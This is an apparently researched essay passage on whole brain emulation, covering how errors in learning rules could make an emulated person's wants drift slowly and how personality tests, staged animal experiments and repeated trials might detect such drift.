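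These cases show mainly that concentrated damage destroys whatever depends on the damaged area. Randomly missed synapses would be spread thinly over the whole brain, so their effect would be much more like being slightly tired or drunk than like EVR's surgery. Consistently misjudging one type of cell, such as a small group in the hypothalamus, would be closer to a lesion. Motivation is therefore probably not more fragile in general, but it is at particular risk from bias, because errors that push a want in one direction do not cancel out and often nobody corrects them.

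### Disorders that no living brain has

Linssen and Koene, citing a 2023 paper by Krzanowski and Krzanowski, warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could make people more prone to mental disorders, or even create new kinds of disorder "not found in nature". This is speculation, but some of the errors described above suggest how it could happen.

In an epileptic seizure, too many neurons fire together. An emulation whose time steps were too long might develop something similar through numerical error, even if the original brain had no disease. Other disorders might have no biological counterpart. A living brain's chemicals adjust to one another as it grows, but an emulation could combine one person's synapses with another's receptors and a third person's hormones. This might cause a form of dread or restlessness that no doctor has seen, and simulated versions of existing drugs might not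 relieve it.

Several individually harmless errors could also add up to a harmful one. Linssen and Koene compare this with the genetics of intelligence, where studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of places in the genome that each affect test scores by a tiny amount.

A problem in an emulation may be an accurate copy of one the original person had. Linssen and Koene point out that if the person had dyslexia, a faithful copy should have it too. If a man had suffered from depression for years, his emulation would probably begin with it, and his doctors would need his medical history to tell an illness he already had from one caused by the copying.

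Cost makes these risks more likely. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations at different prices, so people who could not afford the best might live with mental impairments that richer people avoided. They also suggest that running an emulation for a long time at too low fidelity could damage it. If so, a company that lengthened the simulation's time steps to save money might injure its customer, and Linssen and Koene want the law to establish who would be liable.

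## Slow drift, and whether tests would reveal it

An emulation could match the original person closely on its first day and want quite different things ten years later. An error in a neuron's electrical properties makes its activity wrong immediately, whereas an error in its learning rules makes each day's experience change its synapses by slightly the wrong amount. The emulation might pass every test for months before those changes added up to a noticeably different person.

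### Why learning needs update rules

Suppose a friend tells the emulated mother that her son is engaged. In a model with fixed synapses, the news sets off a pattern of activity that might last for seconds or minutes. Once the activity fades, the network is the same as before, so the same news will surprise her again tomorrow. Henry Molaison forgot events in a similar way after his surgery, but he could still get better at manual tasks with practice, which an emulation with fixed synapses could not do.

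A model that learns needs update rules. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates these rules from forward dynamics and sorts the brain's processes by how long they take. The researcher who wrote it uses the name djbinder, and their online profile lists a physics doctorate and biosecurity work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

| Process | Time it takes | What a model without it would lack |
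|---|---|---|
| A neuron's response to its input | Milliseconds | Any thought or action |
| Brief changes in synapses during use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Normal responses to repeated signals |
| Lasting strengthening or weakening of synapses | Minutes to hours | New memories and habits |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Circuits that reorganise with long experience |

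In one well-studied rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. If a synapse strengthens 1,000 times a day and weakens 1,000 times a day, by 0.1% each time, the changes nearly cancel. But if a modeller makes each strengthening 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the synapse gains about 0.9% a day and doubles in strength in eleven weeks. Living neurons have ways to limit such growth, and a good model would include them. Even so, a ten-year run needs far more accurate rules than a ten-minute one.

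Finding the rules of learning is harder than supplying the computing power to run them. djbinder estimates that learning would roughly double both the memory and the computation an emulation needs. The rules are hard to find because the microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead tissue, so they cannot image the same synapse before and after a week of learning. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, give each one a known input in known chemical surroundings, and then preserve it to see what had changed. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, including equipment, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

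The memo looks optimistic in suggesting that a million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of its neighbours. With 100 to 1,000 types of neuron, that is 1,000 to 10,000 measurements per type, about as many as researchers have needed to model a single signalling pathway inside a cell. Nobody has yet tried to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron.

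### Would the result be coherent but different?

The memo's argument about what would go wrong has three steps.

1. Forward dynamics tolerate large errors. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak.
2. Update rules are sensitive to small molecular changes. Antidepressants alter emotional reactions, and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) impair the formation of memories. A change of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT affects how people think, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of what they have learned.
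3. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would therefore stay coherent but diverge from the original, much as a person might after years on a drug. Friends would recognise it, but its learning, emotions and personality would have changed.

Recovery from brain injury is weaker evidence for the first step than it looks, because the surviving neurons still work properly and the brain reorganises itself around the damage, partly through its update rules. An emulation might instead have a small error in every neuron of a given type. Alcohol and anaesthetics are a closer comparison, since they change how neurons respond from moment to moment throughout the brain, and a moderate dose can disrupt thought badly. Forward dynamics seem to tolerate missing cells much better than a consistent bias.

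Most of the examples in the second step don't isolate the update rules either. Benzodiazepines impair memory, but they also change forward dynamics within minutes by making the brain's main inhibitory receptors respond more strongly. COMT breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and Linssen and Koene explain that people with more dopamine available there tend to do better on memory tasks. That could be an effect on thinking in the moment. Lost sleep is a better example, because it interferes with making the proteins that memories need to last. Together, the examples leave little doubt that small molecular changes matter, but they don't show that these changes matter more for learning than for immediate responses.

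Errors in update rules take longer to appear than errors in forward dynamics. An emulation with badly wrong forward dynamics would probably have seizures or talk nonsense on the first day, and its builders would fix it, but one with wrong update rules would start well.

The comparison with medication in the third step is mildly reassuring. Someone who starts an antidepressant may become less neurotic over some weeks, but the effect usually levels off as the rest of the brain adjusts. An emulation might settle in the same way, unless the faulty rules are the ones that control this adjustment. The memo also describes worse possible outcomes. Wrong rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter, and uploading might simply produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

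### Are individual differences mostly in the wiring?

According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules. If so, researchers would have to work out the rules only once and could then use them in everyone's emulation. The memo gives no evidence that people differ in this way, though some exists. Differences in wiring partly explain why genetically identical flies behave differently, and a lifetime of experience has to leave traces somewhere, most likely at synapses.

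COMT is a counterexample, because people inherit different versions of it. Linssen and Koene mention similar variants in genes for maintaining and repairing cells, such as APOE. Some genes may affect the mind by shaping the wiring as the brain grows, and a scan would record that wiring. Others may affect how quickly an adult learns from a disappointment.

Small differences in rules can also matter more than large differences in wiring, because their effects accumulate. Suppose two women have the same craving for alcohol on the day of their scans, but one loses 1% of her remaining craving each week she stays sober and the other loses 0.5%. After five years of sobriety, the first has about 7% of her original craving left and the second about 27%. If both emulations started from perfect scans but used the average rate, each would have about 14% left, which is wrong for both women.

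If researchers could calculate update rules from the structure of a person's proteins, they could use genome sequences to repeat the calculation cheaply for each new person. But such simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as experiments on real neurons. They would also miss any changes in the rules caused by a person's history.

### A thousand days of drift

A simple model shows how an error in a trait might build up. Let *d* be the difference between the emulation's level of some trait, such as caution, and the level the original person would have had. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. Someone one standard deviation above average is more cautious than about 84% of people. Each day,

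*d*(next) = (1 − *r*) × *d* + *b* + noise

Here *b* is a constant bias from the faulty update rules, and *r* is the fraction of the error corrected each day. The daily noise has a typical size of 0.01, ten times the bias when *b* is 0.001.

| Daily correction, *r* | Time to halve an error | Bias and typical noise after 1,000 days | Bias and typical noise after 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.0 and 0.32 | 10 and 1.0 |
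| 0.001 | About two years | 0.63 and 0.21 | 1.0 and 0.22 |
| 0.01 | About ten weeks | 0.10 and 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.07 |

Without correction, the bias grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. After 1,000 days, an emulation that began with average caution would be more cautious than most people, or more reckless, depending on the direction of the bias. Nobody is 10 standard deviations from average, the figure reached after 27 years, so in reality something would have to stop the drift or the emulation would break down. Correcting 1% of the error each day would keep it at about a tenth of a standard deviation indefinitely.

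The bias would be very hard to detect early on. Even if researchers could measure the trait perfectly every day, they would need about 400 days for the average daily change to reach twice its uncertainty. Running 400 copies for a day each would be faster. It would show how the emulation was changing, but not whether the original person would have changed the same way.

The numbers are made up, and no one knows *r* or *b* for any human want. But the example shows why it matters whether something reliably pulls wants back. With that pull, small errors in the update rules do little harm, but without it almost any bias will eventually matter.

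It also matters what the correction pulls towards, because the wrong target would itself cause drift. Suppose the emulated mother worries 1.5 standard deviations more than average, and her builders gave her generic rules that move everyone 1% closer to the average each day. Half of her extra worry would be gone in ten weeks and nearly all of it within a year.

### What might pull a want back

Homeostasis is the tendency of living things to keep certain quantities steady. Neurons adjust their receptors and ion channels to keep firing at a workable rate, which would protect an emulation against seizures or silence. But the emulation could recover a healthy rhythm, as the crab's stomach circuit does, without recovering the person's level of ambition.

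Habits hold behaviour steady in a different way. A woman who runs every morning strengthens the habit each time, and one missed day makes little difference. But habits can also magnify an error. If the former drinker's emulation gives in once, that drink may make the next one more tempting. In the formula, *r* would then be negative, and at −0.01 an error doubles about every 70 days.

Other people can notice a change in an emulation and object to it. A son may tell his mother that she has become careless, and a colleague may stop trusting her. People are most likely to do this when the change is large and annoys them. Few would complain that a friend was slowly becoming easier to persuade. People also choose company that suits them, so an emulation that was losing interest in honesty might drift towards friends who didn't mind.

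Reflection is the most promising safeguard for considered values. The former drinker's emulation can remember her resolution, notice that she has started making excuses, and decide to avoid bars. This works only if she notices the change and still cares about it. If drift has weakened the value itself, she may conclude that she used to be too strict. A letter the original woman wrote before the scan would help, because its words don't drift, but the emulation could decide to ignore it.

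Studies of ordinary people can help show whether traits return to a level particular to each person. Fraley and Roberts's (2005) mathematical model of personality stability combines chance events, the effects that people and their surroundings have on each other, and constant influences. If only chance mattered, the correlation between two tests of the same people would fall towards zero as the years between the tests increased. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), on the psychology blog Replication Index, explains that with constant influences such as genes, the correlation would level off above zero.

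Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, developed a method to separate the lasting part of personality traits from the part that changes. If traits have a lasting part, a person who becomes unusually anxious for a while will tend to return to their usual level. Replication Index's post *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) describes the best available meta-analysis as inconclusive and uses a German survey that tested personality four times over 12 years.

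To find out whether traits have a lasting part, researchers need long studies with many rounds of testing. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training* reports average correlations of 0.68 between years 1 and 3, 0.69 between years 3 and 6, and 0.56 between years 1 and 6. If the traits had no lasting part and the tests were perfect, the correlation between years 1 and 6 should be about 0.47 (0.68 × 0.69). The higher figure could mean that the traits have a lasting part, but a test with a reliability of about 0.83 would produce the same figure without one, and three rounds of testing can't distinguish these explanations.

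Even a real anchor for personality might not survive emulation. An emulation would inherit any part of the anchor that lies in the person's synapses, and any part that depends on genes if the model included their effects. It would lose the part that came from keeping the same job, home, body and marriage for years. Lumen Learning's *Personality Traits* cites a 2024 meta-analysis that linked marriage, divorce, graduation and new jobs to modest changes in personality, most consistently for work-related events. Becoming an emulation would presumably change more of a person's life than a new job does.

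### How much people change anyway

People change as they age, so an emulation that never changed would be a poor copy. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimated how average scores on five broad traits, which psychologists call the Big Five, differ between the ages of 15 and 90.

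| Trait | Change from 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness (curiosity and imagination) | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

In a typical year, the average for each trait moved up or down by 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations. The bias in the drift example adds 0.365 standard deviations a year if nothing corrects it, which is 14 to 21 times as much. Over three years, that would exceed the change in the average person's extraversion over 75 years.

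Averages understate how much individuals change, since some people become more extraverted while others become less so. Correlations are a better guide. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* gives 20-year correlations of at least 0.83 after correction for measurement error. If two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.83, the typical difference between a person's two scores is √(2 × 0.17), or about 0.58 standard deviations. A drift of half a standard deviation would therefore be ordinary for one person over 20 years, but not over a year or two.

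The benchmark may be too strict for wants, which are narrower than the Big Five. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of how well 178,503 people kept their rank relative to others, found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. It also found that stability rises until young adulthood and increases little after age 25. A good emulation of a 40-year-old should therefore not change much faster than one of a 30-year-old.

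A group of emulations could be at more risk than a single one. When 100 ordinary people each change by about 0.58 in random directions, their average moves by only about 0.06. If 100 emulated people all ran on the same slightly biased update rules, their average would move by the full bias. A committee of trusted emulations might gradually become more reckless at the same rate, so none would stand out.

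### Batteries of tests

Linssen and Koene want tests to guide how much detail an emulation includes, and they propose a large battery of them. Some would measure the simulated network directly, including how often neurons fire, how regular their spikes are, how much they synchronise, and how they respond to a stimulus. Others would test the emulated person's memory, language, attention, planning and dexterity. In one, the person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. More personal tests would cover private memories and professional skills.

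Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the match between the emulation's scores and the original's, so a higher score is not necessarily better. They also want researchers to check that each test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to. No standard battery of tests exists, and nobody knows how close a match is close enough. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient.

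Most of the tests they describe measure competence. They also mention tests of social understanding and helpfulness, personality tests, and questionnaires about mystical experience, but hardly any test that would show how strongly a person wants a drink or how much they would give up for a brother. EVR, a surgery patient who did very well on intelligence tests but ruined his finances, would have passed many of these tests.

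Linssen and Koene point out that becoming an upload could itself change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. Someone who no longer has a body to feed, or no longer expects to die at 80, may reasonably want different things, and that would not be an error in the copy. To distinguish such changes from copying errors, they suggest giving the tests straight after the upload, before the new life has had time to affect the person.

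That is a sensible way to find errors in the scan and in the forward dynamics, but it would miss errors in the update rules, because they would have had no time to act. Researchers would need to repeat the tests for years, and by then a change could come from wrong rules, from ordinary ageing or from life as an upload. Comparing several emulations would not show which, because they might share both the wrong rules and the unfamiliar life of an upload. Researchers could learn more by running the same person on two versions of the model, one more detailed than the other, in the same surroundings. If the two came to want different things, at least one version must have the wrong rules.

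Zanichelli and colleagues include a scale for how long a model can learn, from seconds to days to years, and another for how much of a personality it represents. They also call for testing how a model behaves in a body and how it responds when researchers disturb it, not only whether it predicts neural activity. Recordings alone could not reveal slow drift, because the longest recordings of brain activity in every species are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than a lifespan.

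### How small a change can a test detect?

Psychologists usually study change in groups, where measurement errors average out. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* distinguishes change in a group's average, change in people's ranking, change in the pattern of traits within one person, and differences in how much individuals change. Someone deciding whether to trust one emulation can't use a group's average or ranking and has to compare one person's scores before and after.

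Suppose a personality test has a reliability of 0.85, so that people who have not changed at all would get scores that correlate at 0.85 if they took it twice. The typical error in one score is √(1 − 0.85), or 0.39 standard deviations. The difference between two scores contains two such errors. To be 95% sure that a difference is more than error, it must exceed

1.96 × √2 × √(1 − 0.85) ≈ 1.07 standard deviations

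This is larger than the average change in any of the Big Five between the ages of 15 and 90. In the drift example with no correction, the emulation would take nearly three years to drift that far. If its caution had changed by half a standard deviation, the test would detect the change only about 15% of the time.

A study of chimpanzees found a similar difference between groups and individuals. People who knew the animals rated their personalities twice, ten years apart. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* reports that the average rating changed for three traits, but most animals showed a reliable change in only one of them.

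Better tests, and more of them, would lower the threshold. With a reliability of 0.95, it falls to 0.62. Four independent tests before the scan and four afterwards, each with a reliability of 0.85, would bring it down to 0.54. After a destructive scan, only the emulation can take more tests. If the original person took a test of that reliability only once, the threshold can never fall below about 0.76, however often the emulation repeats it. Anyone who plans to be emulated should therefore take many tests over several years before the scan. Repetition reduces only random error, however, so it would not correct for someone who always describes himself as more patient than he is.

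Tests of what people want may be less dependable than tests of broad traits. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined 358 measures of willingness to take risks, with data from 579,114 people. Stability varied widely between measures, and self-reports were more stable than choices in experimental tasks. An emulation's choices in such tasks seem closer to real conduct than its questionnaire answers, but a change in them would be harder to tell from chance.

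### Rare situations, altered judges and a wish to pass

Some of the most important motives show only in rare situations. An emulated official might refuse small bribes for years but accept one that would save his daughter's life, even though the original would have refused that too. Testers could stage such situations in a simulated world, but they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the emulation fails less than once in 1,000 trials. They would also have to think of the right situations, which is hard because weaknesses in a brain's circuits can stay hidden until two kinds of stress coincide. Frightening an emulation thousands of times to see how it reacts would also be cruel if it can suffer.

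The emulation's own opinion of whether it has changed is useful but unreliable. To judge that it feels the same as ever, it compares its present wants with its old ones, which it remembers using its present brain. If its emotional reactions have weakened, its memory of a quarrel may seem milder too, so it would notice no change. A questionnaire item about whether a person worries "a lot" has the same weakness, because the person's idea of "a lot" can shift.

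Friends and relatives can provide a second opinion, but they may not be looking for change. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. Respondents thought personality traits changed less than nearly everything else, including health, income and self-esteem, but survey data showed that traits often change as much or more. A husband who assumes that character is fixed may attribute his emulated wife's new coldness to a bad month.

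An emulation may also have strong reasons to pass, because its legal status, job, access to its children and perhaps its continued existence could depend on the result. It would remember how the original answered the questionnaires, so it could give the same answers even if they were no longer true. If its family acted as judges, it would know what they expected to hear. Linssen and Koene note that test-takers may exaggerate or fake, knowingly or not, and that designers can include questions that expose inconsistent answers. Such questions work better against careless exaggeration than against someone with all the memories of the person they are imitating.

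Researchers could test an emulation in ways that they cannot test a living person. They could save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask the question in another way, so that it could not remember its first answer and make the second one match. If the emulated drinker said that she no longer thought about alcohol, they could also check whether her reward circuits responded to the sight of a bottle. But they would need to know what response to expect. Brain imaging of the original woman could give a rough idea, if someone had done it in time. Both methods would invade the emulation's privacy, and restoring a saved state would erase whatever she had experienced since it was saved.

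### Staged tests in animals

Animals avoid some of these problems. A mouse doesn't know that it is taking a test, has no account of itself to keep consistent, and shows what it wants by what it does. The memo suggests scanning and emulating at least one mouse before any person, and checking the emulation against the mouse's behaviour. It allows two to four months for this, with one or two rounds of correction, and mentions monkeys as a possible further step. A few months might be long enough to find a missing receptor, but would be too short to find a slow drift unless the emulation ran much faster than life. At five times normal speed, the highest the memo describes as plausible, 1,000 emulated days would take 200 real days.

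Researchers could build up the tests in stages, starting with animals whose preferences they had measured several times.

- In the first stage, each emulation would have to show its own animal's preferences on the day it started, and not just those of the species.
- Next, it would have to learn. Researchers could give it a new taste followed by simulated illness, or move its food, and see whether it changed its preferences as fast as living animals do.
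- After that, they would disturb it. They could make a rat more willing to gamble by activating certain receptors for a week, then stop and time how long it took to return to its old habits. Doing the same to the emulation would show whether its wants recovered at the same speed. This would be a direct measurement of *r*.
- Finally, they would leave a group of emulations running in ordinary surroundings for months and compare them with a group of living animals that had started with similar preferences.

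The last stage has to compare groups because the scan kills the original, so an emulation can't be tested alongside its own animal. Groups also make small changes easier to detect. With 20 emulations, 20 living animals and tests with a reliability of 0.85, measurement error alone would hide an average drift smaller than about 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for a single animal. With 100 in each group, the limit would be about 0.15. Real differences in how individuals change would raise both group limits somewhat.

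Researchers could also use the staged tests to find out which details matter. They might run each emulation with and without changes in gene expression, or with generic instead of individual receptor numbers. If leaving out a detail made no difference after a simulated year, they could probably omit it from a larger brain for at least that long. If the preferences of every emulation drifted towards the species average, they would know that a generic rule was erasing individual differences.

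Mice live for only two or three years, so even a perfect result in mice would leave drift over decades untested. Longer-lived animals such as monkeys would help, but their brains are far larger and a comparison group would take decades to age. Animals also can't show whether an emulation would keep a promise it had come to regret. Researchers would have to test that on the first emulated people, and it would be prudent to give those people little power and keep testing them for years.
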